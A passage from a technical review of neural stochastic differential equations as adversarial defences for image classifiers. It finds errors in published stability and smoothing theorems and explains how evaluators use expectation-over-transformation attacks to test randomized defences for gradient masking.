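Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1. Nobody knows C or α for a real network. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and even with the constants of the step example and σ = 0.3, this makes the right-hand side 2.3. The theorem therefore establishes that the averaged classifier is continuous, with a bound that tightens as noise increases, but it does not explain resistance to the attacks researchers normally use.

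The second theorem makes a more striking claim. Wang and colleagues state it for an equation that runs forward from a starting function, and note that reversing time gives a similar estimate for the classifier. In the notation used here,

$$\lVert\nabla u\rVert_\infty \le e^{\gamma-\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert_\infty + \lVert\nabla g\rVert_\infty\right),$$

where γ is the fastest rate at which the drift can steepen the function. Noise would then reduce the maximum slope exponentially in σ², without limit.

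The proof tracks the quantity (μu² + ‖∇u‖²)e^(−2λt), with two constants μ and λ still to choose, and uses the maximum principle to show that its largest value never grows. This works if

$$\lambda\mu \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda + \mu\sigma^2 - \gamma \ge 0.$$

Wang and colleagues set μ = 1 and λ = γ − σ². This satisfies the second condition exactly but violates the first when σ² exceeds γ, because λ is then negative. The proof also drops a factor of one half, using σ²Δu where the theorem's equation has ½σ²Δu. With the half restored, the second condition contains μσ²/2, the exponent becomes γ − σ²/2, and the argument holds only up to σ² = 2γ, beyond which the exponential gain stops.

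The theorem is false for large noise, not just unproven. A counterexample in one dimension has no drift (so γ = 0) and σ = 2. The function g rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1, stays at 1 for a very long way and then returns to 0 with slope −1. The theorem limits the smoothed function's maximum slope to 2e⁻⁴, or 0.037. But its slope in the middle of the rise is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 lies within 0.5 of zero, which is 0.197. With no drift, the slope of a smoothed step falls in proportion to 1/σ, far more slowly than e^(−σ²).

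A different choice of constants rescues a useful result. With λ = 0 and μ = 2γ/σ², both corrected conditions hold, and the same argument gives

$$\lVert\nabla u\rVert_\infty^2 \le \frac{2\gamma}{\sigma^2}\lVert g\rVert_\infty^2 + \lVert\nabla g\rVert_\infty^2.$$

With γ = 5 and a final layer whose maximum value and maximum slope are both 1, the drift can steepen a noiseless classifier to a slope of e⁵, or about 148. With noise at σ = 0.3, the repaired bound limits the slope to about 10.6, whereas the published formula gives 271. The case for smoothing at low noise levels is therefore stronger than the published theorem suggests, because noise replaces the exponential dependence on γ with a square-root dependence. The main text of the conference version states only the first theorem.

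### How EnResNet is built

EnResNet, the network that Wang and colleagues built on this theory, is an ensemble of ordinary ResNets with Gaussian noise after every residual mapping:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f(h_l;w_l) + \sigma_l z, \qquad \sigma_l = a\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(h_l + f(h_l;w_l)\big)}$$

The coefficient a is a hyperparameter, and the variance ties the noise to the scale of the activations. If the noise had a fixed size, training could make it negligible by enlarging the activations. The scaling prevents this, but it also makes the noise depend on the state, whereas the theorems assume a constant σ.

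They trained with a noise level of 0.1 per block. The σ of the differential equation is this level divided by √Δt, according to Wang, Bao and Shi. ResNet20 has nine residual blocks, so Δt is 1/9 and σ is about 0.3, in units of the activations' spread. A 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks, so the same setting gives a σ of about 0.73. The match with the theory is also loose because a ResNet changes the dimensions of its feature maps between stages, while the equation assumes a single space throughout.

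The ensemble consists of several noisy copies, five in the case of En₅ResNet20. The copies train jointly on the loss of their combined prediction. Adversarial training uses ten PGD steps of size 2/255 from a random starting point, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

The copies have separate weights, but the Feynman–Kac formula averages over noise paths through a single network, so a direct implementation has to share weights, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested shared weights, averaging five noisy passes through one adversarially trained ResNet20, instead of using a single pass, raised clean accuracy from 77.21% to 77.99% and robust accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Five copies with separate weights reached 82.52% on clean images. Most of the ensemble's advantage over a single noisy network therefore comes from its extra capacity, and Wang and colleagues give that capacity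 as their reason for not sharing weights.

The smoothing account can still hold even though averaging brought only a small gain. Even with a single pass, the probability of a correct answer is an average over noise paths, so it varies smoothly with the input. But EnResNet is a poor test of the account because it combines noise with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the noisy networks lost nearly all their accuracy under a 20-step attack.

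A later experiment gives cleaner evidence that smoothness helps, because its network has no noise in the forward pass and so random gradients cannot explain the gain. In *An Axiomatized PDE Model of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a deterministic ResNet18 without adversarial training, adding a penalty for departing from the diffusion equation at points near the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, rose from 0% to 17.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.18% to 88.54%. With half the diffusion (σ² = 0.1 instead of 0.2) and the same penalty weight, AutoAttack accuracy was 11.11% and clean accuracy was 89.95%. More smoothing therefore increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, as the theory predicts. The robustness is modest, though, and it came from a penalty on the output function itself, so the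 experiment does not show how much of this smoothing the noise inside a neural SDE can provide.

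## The case that noise only hides the gradient

The stability and smoothing accounts both assume that a noisy network's higher accuracy under PGD reflects a change in how the network classifies images. Sceptics argue instead that the noise only misleads the attack, an effect called gradient masking. This argument is older than the neural SDE classifier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference whose resistance to white-box attacks had been claimed but not proven. Seven relied on gradients that were of little use to an attacker. The paper identified three causes of such gradients, one of which was randomness at test time.

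### A gradient that changes with every pass

When a network draws a new noise path on every pass, the gradient has one part common to all paths and another specific to the current path. Following the common part raises the loss on average, but the path-specific part changes to an unrelated one at the next step. If the path-specific part is much larger, PGD moves mostly at random within the allowed set and ends at a perturbation far less harmful than the worst one available.

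The possibility that noise only hides the gradient is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' attack experiment. PGD had exact gradients for the neural ODE but not for the neural SDEs, so the attack would have been weaker against the SDEs even if all the networks had been equally robust.

The size of the problem depends on the type of noise. Differentiating one Euler–Maruyama step in one dimension gives

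$$\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k} = 1 + f'(h_k)\,\Delta t + G'(h_k)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z_k$$

and the gradient over the whole depth is the product of these factors. With additive noise G′ is zero, so the draws affect the gradient only indirectly, by moving the state to places where the drift has a different slope. With multiplicative noise G′ equals σ, and every draw enters the gradient directly. (The earlier three-step example is linear and starts at 1, so its two noisy outputs, 1.664 and 1.992, are also the gradients along those two paths.)

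*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compares several randomized defences under PGD and reports that their measured robustness correlated strongly with the standard deviation of the input gradient. Dropout and Gaussian noise gave little protection. The paper's proposed defence had more scattered gradients and resisted the attack much better. A sceptic would say that the test measured this scatter rather than robustness.

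### Averaging the gradient

EOT removes most of the scatter. Let F_ω(x) be the network's output on noise path ω. Then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_\omega(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x F_\omega(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x F_{\omega_k}(x)$$

The gradient of the averaged classifier equals the average of the gradients over noise paths, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging gradients over K sampled paths. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

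The identity holds under two conditions. First, the distribution of the noise must not depend on the image. If it did, changing a pixel would also change the probability of each path, an effect the right-hand side omits. Second, the output on each path must vary continuously with the image, with a slope whose size has a finite average over paths. The step function from the smoothing account violates the second condition because its output on each path jumps between 0 and 1. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the average gradient is zero too, although the averaged score Φ(x/σ) has a nonzero slope. An attacker who averaged these gradients would learn nothing, however large K was, so attacks use the network's scores instead of its final votes.

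A neural SDE normally meets both conditions. The Gaussian draws z do not depend on the image, even when the size of the noise does. The gradients are well behaved when f and G are Lipschitz, the solver takes a finite number of steps, and the final layer is smooth.

The results that Athalye and colleagues obtained with this method are now history, but they changed how researchers test random defences. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, is a relative of dropout that switches off units with probabilities that depend on their activations. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% with a limit of 0.031. (The pruning probabilities depend on the image, so the first condition fails, but the approximate gradient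 was good enough.)

Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by resizing and padding each image at random. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%. Guo and colleagues reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for their best input transformations, some of them random, and considered it crucial that the attacker did not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by combining EOT with an approximate gradient for the steps that have no usable one. They also attacked adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

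These figures show that random gradients can account for all of a large measured gain in robustness. Because none of the defences was a neural SDE, the figures do not show that neural SDEs fail.

### The attack on a neural SDE

For an ℓ∞ limit, the full procedure is as follows.

1. Start from the clean image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Draw K independent Brownian paths.
3. Solve the SDE along each path, starting from the same image, to get K outputs.
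4. Combine the outputs into one loss.
5. Differentiate the loss back through the final layer, every solver step and the first convolution block to the pixels, using the same draws as in the forward pass.
6. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of this gradient, and project back into the allowed set.
7. Discard the paths, draw K new ones and repeat from step 3.
8. After the last step, test the image on paths that the attack never used.

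If the loss is taken on the average output, one step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_{k} g\big(h^{(k)}(T)\big),\, y\Big)\right)$$

where h^(k)(T) is the final state on path k.

Approximating the gradient avoids the large amount of memory needed to differentiate through the solver, but it can make an attack much weaker. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked a classifier that applies many random transformations to each image. On a version in which every transformation was differentiable, accuracy was 65.3% under an attack with approximate gradients and 26.1% under one with exact gradients. Both attacks used EOT, so averaging did not make up for the wrong gradient. A deep solver can also produce vanishing or exploding gradients,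 another of the causes that Athalye and colleagues list, and a larger K does not fix those either.

### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

The attacker can compute a loss on each path and average the K losses, or average the K outputs and compute one loss. Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the two methods give the same gradient for a loss that is linear in the outputs, such as the score of a fixed wrong class minus the score of the right one. The gradients differ for the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class.

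Suppose a two-class network has ten equally likely paths. Under perturbation A, nine paths give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it one in a million. Under perturbation B, all ten give it 0.45.

| | Average of the losses | Average probability of the correct class | Loss of the average | Averaged classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.21 | right |
| B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | wrong |

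An attacker who maximises the average loss chooses A, which doesn't fool the averaged classifier, but would fool it by maximising the averaged classifier's loss and so choosing B.

The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. If p_k is the correct class's probability on path k and L_k the loss there, then

$$\nabla\left(-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla L_k$$

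Averaging the outputs gives more weight to the paths that still classify the image correctly and almost none to those the attack has already fooled, whereas averaging the losses would give every path a weight of 1/K.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared ways of averaging an attack over random draws, using a random-transformation defence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Averaging cross-entropy losses, the version of EOT then in common use, gave the weakest attack. Averaging probabilities before computing the loss was stronger, and averaging the raw scores (the logits) was stronger still, with either cross-entropy or a linear loss. The stronger attacks also had gradients that varied less between draws.

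### What fixing the seeds changes

If the attacker fixes the random seeds, every step uses the same K paths, so the problem becomes deterministic and PGD makes steady progress. But the perturbation can overfit to those paths and fail on the fresh ones that the defender draws. Athalye and colleagues give this explanation for the weakness of the attack by Xie and colleagues, which optimised against a small, fixed set of random patterns. Step 7 above is meant to prevent this.

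If the defender's seeds are also fixed and the attacker knows them, the network becomes deterministic. This departs from the usual threat model but is a useful diagnostic. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends that anyone who proposes a random defence also evaluate a deterministic counterpart. Switching off the noise in a neural SDE gives one such counterpart, but it is a different classifier from the average over all noise paths. An average over a fixed set of, say, 20 paths is closer. The attacker can compute its exact gradient, so scatter in the gradient cannot explain any robustness it has. However, an average over so few paths may be rougher than the true one.

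### How many paths to average

Suppose a gradient coordinate is normally distributed across paths, with a mean of 0.2 standard deviations. The average of K draws then has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.2√K). The table also shows how this affects an attack in the simple case where the loss is linear in the pixels and all coordinates are alike. The perturbation limit is 8/255, and PGD takes steps of 2/255.

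| K | Chance that the sign is right | Loss increase from one full-size step, relative to an exact gradient | Loss increase after many PGD steps, relative to an exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 35% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.81 | 63% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 95% | 99% |

A single step moves a pixel by the full 8/255 in the right or the wrong direction, so its average benefit is 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the sign is right. PGD does better because it draws new noise at every step, which partly averages the noise out. With K = 1 it still settles at less than half the possible increase, because some steps move pixels back from the useful limit after they have reached it. More steps of the same size do not prevent this, but smaller steps or a larger K would help.

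If a gradient coordinate's mean is r standard deviations from zero, averaging K of about (2/r)² paths gives a 98% chance of the right sign. This requires 100 paths when r is 0.2 and 1,600 when it is 0.05. Since r varies between pixels, images and networks, evaluators have to find K by experiment. They run the attack on the same thousand images with K = 1, 5, 20 and 100, for example, keeping the number of steps, the restarts and the success rule constant. If robust accuracy is still falling at the largest K, they need to try larger values.

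Published attacks mostly use few draws. Athalye and colleagues used 10 against activation pruning, and Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used 16 against their own defence. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, found that their attack stopped getting stronger at 20 to 30 draws, but used 15 in their main evaluation to save computation. These numbers do not transfer to other networks.

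A plateau as K increases shows only that more paths do not improve this particular attack. Against the Imagenette defence, the standard EOT attack left 70.8% accuracy, while Sitawarin and colleagues' attack left 6.3%. The difference came from the loss, scaling the gradient to give skip connections more weight, and an optimiser with momentum. Accuracy was 51% without momentum and 23% with the new optimiser alone. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (33.8% against 29.9%), so the standard attack is not always badly misleading, but one cannot know in advance when it will be.

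The number of attack steps needs the same treatment as K. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy began to level off. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tracks the probability that classifiers assigned to the wrong answer as an attack proceeded. Without randomness, this probability reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With one randomized defence, it took 35 iterations to reach 0.6 at the lower noise level and 100 at the higher one. The probability eventually approached 1 for all the defences, so stopping the attack after 20 steps would have made a delay look like robustness.

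An attack on one image with T steps, R restarts and K paths takes T × R × K forward passes and as many backward passes, plus the passes that check the result. With 20 steps, five restarts and 20 paths, that is 2,000 passes in each direction, compared with 100 for ordinary PGD with the same steps and restarts. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 20 million passes in each direction, and each pass through a neural SDE consists of many solver steps. The paths can run in parallel if memory allows. Hill and colleagues, whose defence is unusually slow, report that one evaluation of the CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards.

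Some defenders treat the extra computation an attack requires as protection. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) needed 250 iterations per attack instead of 50 when they averaged over five draws, and they note that this makes the attack harder. Athalye and colleagues disagree, arguing that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Running 2,000 passes is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who only needs to fool a classifier on one image.

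### What counts as success

A deterministic network classifies a given image the same way on every pass, but a random network may misclassify it on only some passes. The random network's reported accuracy therefore depends on the rule for counting an image as broken. The table gives the probability that an image counts as broken under four rules, assuming independent passes and two classes.

| Chance of an error per pass | One pass | Majority of 150 passes | At least one error in 20 tries | Ten errors in ten passes |
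|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 99% | 100% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

If every test image were like those in the first row, robust accuracy would be 90% with one pass, 100% with a vote and 12% if the attacker had 20 tries.

The right rule for counting errors depends on how people use the classifier. If a user runs a single pass, the test should measure the chance of error on that pass. If the user averages many passes, the test should average them too. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and benefit from one mistake, as with a content filter, the test should count the image as misclassified when any pass is wrong. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker. A test that uses this rule should also apply it to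 clean images, since a 2% error rate per pass becomes a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 passes.

Athalye and colleagues also applied the strictest rule for the attacker, which counts an image as broken only if the network misclassifies it ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell below 10% with activation pruning and to 0.0% with the resizing defence. The attacks had therefore changed the network's typical answer, not merely exploited unlucky random draws.

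Hill and colleagues argue that when a defence averages over repeated passes, the averaged classifier is what should be tested, and an attack succeeds only if a good estimate of the average gives the wrong class. Their own defence purifies an image before classification with 1,500 small steps, each of which follows the gradient of a learned function and adds Gaussian noise. This is an Euler–Maruyama scheme, so the defence amounts to an SDE placed in front of an ordinary classifier.

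Chance errors accumulate during an attack. Suppose that an average of 15 passes errs 1% of the time on an image that the averaged classifier gets right. An attack with 50 steps and five restarts has 250 chances to hit such an error, and the probability of at least one is 92%. Hill and colleagues therefore use 15 passes to compute gradients and screen for possible successes, then check every candidate with 150 new passes. If the larger sample still gives the right class, the attack continues.

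This rule protects the defender from bad luck, but it does not make the attack stronger. The purification defence kept 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations computed on the bare classifier, and 54.9% when the attack accounted for the purification. The second attack still used a simple approximation in place of the gradient through the 1,500 purification steps, so the true accuracy under attack could be lower.

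### Attacks that are adaptive but incomplete

After 2018 most defenders began to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen recent defences it examined, using methods that were already well known. Nearly all of the thirteen came with an adaptive evaluation, but defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new one required.

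For random classifiers, this means adding EOT to a standard attack is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence as directly as possible, with a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always correspond to stronger attacks. Averaged cross-entropy is not consistent when the target is the averaged classifier, as perturbations A and B showed. One of the thirteen defences was ME-Net, which masks random parts of an image and reconstructs them. Hill and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 94% on clean images and 15% under an attack with EOT.

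Standard attack packages can also be misleading. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may happen by chance if the network is random. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 85.5% accuracy when they combined AutoAttack with EOT against the Imagenette defence, while their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

Tramèr and colleagues also warn about adversarial training with a weak attack, since a model trained on poor adversarial examples will not resist better ones. Sitawarin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their Imagenette defence on a 50-step version of their attack, and robust accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. A noisy network trained against single-path PGD risks the same problem.

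Some signs of masked gradients take little computation to check. Athalye and colleagues suspect masking if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Accuracy should also fall as the limit on the perturbation grows, and reach zero when there is no limit. For a neural SDE, another easy check is to compute perturbations on the noise-free network and test them on the noisy one. If they work better than perturbations from the full attack, the full attack is not working properly.

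### The defenders' reply

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that the averaged function is smoother, because the gradient scatter that hinders the attacker also flattens the average. In the example above, where each gradient coordinate has a mean of 0.2 standard deviations, a typical gradient on one path is about five times as long as the mean gradient. The averaged classifier is therefore about one-fifth as steep as the network on a single path. Smoothing and gradient hiding both predict the correlation between gradient scatter and measured robustness.

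EOT helps separate the two effects. As K grows, the attacker's gradient approaches that of the averaged classifier, and the measured robustness that came from scatter should disappear. Whatever remains against a strong attack comes from the function itself. Däubener and Fischer tested several random networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using up to 1,000 draws per gradient. More draws lowered accuracy on all of them. With 100 draws, a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout probability of 0.6 had 47.0% accuracy, against 42.8% for one with a probability of 0.3. Those figures come from a single-step attack, so they overstate both networks' robustness, but Däubener and Fischer report that extra draws also lowered accuracy under PGD with 100 iterations.

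They attribute the remaining robustness to the defender drawing new noise after the attacker has finished. Even an attacker with unlimited draws cannot know the best direction in which to perturb the image for the network that will classify it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes expectation over transformation (EOT) as a transfer attack, because it optimises against the average over random instances and is then tested on one of them.

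This is true of a single secret pass, but it explains less than it seems to. For a linear classifier with margin m, the lead of the correct class over its rival, Däubener and Fischer show that an attack δ fails exactly when

$$\frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert\cos\theta} > \lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where θ is the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and cos θ is positive. If the defender averages more passes, θ shrinks, which helps the attacker, but so does the length of the gradient, and the average of their product stays the same. The measured accuracies agree. The network with a dropout probability of 0.6 kept 47.2% under attack when it classified with one pass and 47.0% when it averaged a hundred. For an attacker with many draws, that product is close to the slope of the averaged classifier. The protection that remains therefore comes from a large margin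 relative to this slope, and it would survive even if the defender stopped drawing new noise and could compute the average exactly.

Averaging also makes no difference against some defences. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its randomized classifier. The classifier also stayed robust under 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and a gradient-free attack did worse than gradient-based ones. Scattered gradients are therefore unlikely to explain this classifier's robustness, though the Imagenette result is a reason not to treat a standard EOT attack as conclusive.

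## Whether the stability theorem limits an attacker

An attacker has to change the averaged classifier's expected output to fool it. The stability theorem bounds a different quantity, the long-run growth rate of a perturbation along almost every individual noise path. The toy equation that Liu and colleagues used to motivate the theorem, dx = x dt + σx dB, is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much the two can differ.

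### Decay on almost every path, growth on average

The toy error at depth t is x₀ exp((1 − σ²/2)t + σB_t). The average of exp(pσB_t) over all noise paths is exp(p²σ²t/2), so the p-th moment of the error, meaning the average of its p-th power, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x(t)|^p = |x_0|^p \exp\left(\Big(p + \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\sigma^2\Big)t\right)$$

For p = 1 the noise term vanishes, and the mean error grows as eᵗ for every σ. For p = 2 the mean square grows as e^((2+σ²)t), so noise makes it grow faster, even though the median shrinks. The table gives the factor by which an error changes over one unit of depth.

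| σ | Median | Mean | Root mean square | Paths on which the error grows | Paths needed to estimate the mean to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 96% | 28 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 2.72 | 8.4 | 47% | 850 |
| 2.8 | 0.054 | 2.72 | 137 | 15% | 250,000 |

(The last column gives the number of paths at which the standard error is 10% of the mean. It comes from the relative variance of the factor, which is e^(σ²) − 1.)

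At σ = 2.8, half of the mean comes from paths on which B₁ exceeds 2.8, and only about one path in 390 is of this kind. A simulation with a hundred runs has a 77% chance of containing no such path, in which case its average will usually appear to decay. Liu and colleagues introduce their idea with a toy simulation that averages over multiple runs to cancel out the volatility. They compared σ = 0 with σ = 2.8 and concluded that noise can control the error, but with enough runs the two averages would have been the same curve.

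Mathematicians have long distinguished almost sure exponential stability from p-th moment exponential stability, in which the average p-th power of the solution decays exponentially. Elgrou, Rhandi and Salhi (2026), in *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise*, worked out both for a broad class of linear equations with a single source of multiplicative noise. If a is the net damping that the equation has without noise, they show for p ≥ 1 that

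$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y(t)\rVert^p \le \exp\left(-\Big(pa - \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\sigma^2\Big)t\right)\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y(0)\rVert^p$$

In the toy equation, a is −1. The noise term never helps in this bound, so the bound gives decay only where the equation was already stable without noise. Moment stability implies almost sure stability in this setting, but the reverse fails because a few paths with very large values can keep the average high. *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional feedback* (2026) notes that multiplicative noise can destroy mean-square stability or produce almost sure stability, depending on its strength and on the sign of the drift. With the stable drift −x and σ² = 6, nearly every path decays faster than it would without noise, at a rate of 4 instead of 1, but the mean square, which would shrink without noise, grows as e^(4t).

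A cleverer analysis of the corollary's assumptions cannot close the gap. The corollary applies to every drift with Lipschitz constant L, including f(h) = Lh, for which the mean difference between two images grows as e^(LT) at any noise level. If the final layer is linear and the user averages its raw scores, the averaged classifier for this drift is exactly the noise-free network, so the noise makes it no harder to attack, even though the theorem gives a decay rate for almost every path.

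The extreme spread of the gradients does not protect the toy network either. The derivative of x(T) with respect to x₀ is exp((1 − σ²/2)T + σB_T), which varies enormously between paths but is always positive. A PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign, so the attacker learns as much from one path as from 250,000. The same holds in many dimensions when the drift is linear and one Brownian motion drives every coordinate. Elgrou and colleagues show that the noisy solution is then the noise-free one multiplied by a positive random number, so the gradient of the score difference between two classes points in the same direction on every path. Noise can mask the gradient only if it changes this direction, through a nonlinear drift or separate noise in each coordinate.

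### What a shared noise path can prove

The theorem's use of one Brownian path for both images looks like a flaw, but it is a legitimate step. An expectation depends only on the distribution of the noise for one image, and it makes no difference how the analyst pairs the paths of two images. With F_ω(x) as the output on path ω,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}F_\omega(x+\delta) - \mathbb{E}F_\omega(x)\right| \le \mathbb{E}\left|F_\omega(x+\delta) - F_\omega(x)\right|$$

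The left-hand side is the change in the averaged classifier, and the right-hand side is what the shared path allows one to bound.

A defender can also answer the objection about the mean by pointing out that class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a path where the hidden error grows a thousandfold does no more harm than one where it grows just enough to flip the answer. Suppose the final outputs differ by min(|ε|, 1), where ε is the hidden error at depth 1, and the initial error is 0.1. Without noise the difference is 0.27. Noise with σ = 2.8 lowers its expected value by about 70%, to 0.079, of which 0.031 comes from paths that reach the cap.

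The argument works for more than the toy. Since min(x, 1) is never larger than x^p for p between 0 and 1, averaging the finite-depth bound on the perturbation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\min(\lVert\varepsilon_T\rVert, 1) \le \lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert^p\,\exp\left(p\Big(L - \frac{(1-p)\sigma^2}{2}\Big)T\right)$$

for any drift with Lipschitz constant L and one shared source of multiplicative noise. When σ² is above 2L, some small p makes the exponent negative, so the average of a bounded difference does decay exponentially. In the toy case the best choice is p = 0.67, and the bound comes to 0.18. That is more than twice the true value but still below the noise-free 0.27. So for bounded outputs the stability theorem does have a consequence for the averaged classifier.

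Oh, Lim and Kim (2024), in *Stable Neural Stochastic Differential Equations in Analyzing Irregular Time Series Data*, tried to prove more. They remark that the earlier neural SDE paper "merely reiterates the well-known results for stability", and they aim to bound the change in the distribution of outputs when the input shifts by a root-mean-square distance ρ. For multiplicative noise with σ² > 2L and large enough T, their bound on the Wasserstein distance (the least average distance one has to move outputs to turn one distribution into the other) is

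$$W_1 \le L_F\, e^{-(\sigma^2-2L)T/2}\,(1+\rho),$$

where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the final layers.

The bound fails in a simple case where the drift is −x (so L = 1), the final layer is the identity, and two positive inputs differ by ρ. The mean outputs then differ by exactly ρe^(−T) for every σ, so the Wasserstein distance between the outputs is at least that large. With σ² = 6 and ρ = 0.1, the theorem allows at most 1.1e^(−2T). The true distance is more than 13 times this limit at T = 5, and the ratio grows with depth. For any σ² above 4, the bound fails once T is large enough.

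The proof goes wrong in the step from individual paths to averages. It uses Egorov's theorem to make the decay uniform outside a set of paths with small probability. Oh and colleagues correctly note that these exceptional paths contribute a leftover term, which they make small by choosing a large T. They then absorb this term into the exponential bound. That requires the term to shrink exponentially at the same rate, which the proof does not establish. The supporting lemma, which bounds the mean square of the hidden state at all depths, also fails here. It gives a bound of about 20 times the starting value, while the true mean square grows as e^(4T).

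### Shrinking the useful differences too

Above the threshold, the differences between classes shrink to zero along with the attacker's perturbation, which is a more serious problem for the stability account. In the limit of infinite depth, an averaged classifier with bounded outputs therefore gives every image the same answer, so it is perfectly stable but can't distinguish one class from another.

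Real networks stay below that extreme, so the fairer question is whether a moderate amount of noise shrinks the attacker's perturbation more than it shrinks the distance between classes. The toy equation with capped outputs gives a first indication, using a starting difference of 0.1 for the attack and 1 for two images from different classes.

| σ | Expected difference caused by the attack | Expected difference between the classes | Ratio |
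|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2.8 | 0.079 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The attack causes less change in absolute terms, but slightly more relative to the separation that the classifier relies on. Before the cap, both differences change by the same factor on every path, so their ratio stays at 0.1. The cap cuts the larger difference more often, so the capped ratio is higher than 0.1 even without noise.

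The network version of this argument needs only the perturbation equation. For one shared source of multiplicative noise, Itô's formula gives

$$d\log\lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \left(\frac{\varepsilon^{\top}f_\Delta}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)dt + \sigma\,dB$$

The first term depends on which two images one compares, and it lies between −L and L. The other two are the same for every pair. Suppose ε is the difference between an image and its attacked version, and η is the difference between the same image and one from another class. Subtracting one equation from the other removes both noise terms, so that

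$$\frac{\lVert\varepsilon_T\rVert}{\lVert\eta_T\rVert} \le e^{2LT}\,\frac{\lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert}{\lVert\eta_0\rVert}$$

on every path. This guarantee doesn't contain σ. It is the same one that a neural ODE has with no noise at all, so whatever the corollary gains by shrinking the perturbation, it loses again once one measures the perturbation against the distance between classes. A final layer trained on the shrunken features can restore the lost separation by using larger weights, but these enlarge the attacker's contribution by the same factor.

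When the drift is linear, a result of Elgrou and colleagues implies that the noise multiplies the whole final state by one positive random number. If the last layer is also linear, with no constant term, the noise multiplies all the class scores by that same number and their order doesn't change. Every path then gives the same class as the noise-free network, so every adversarial example against that network works on every path. This holds for any σ, including values at which the corollary guarantees extremely fast decay.

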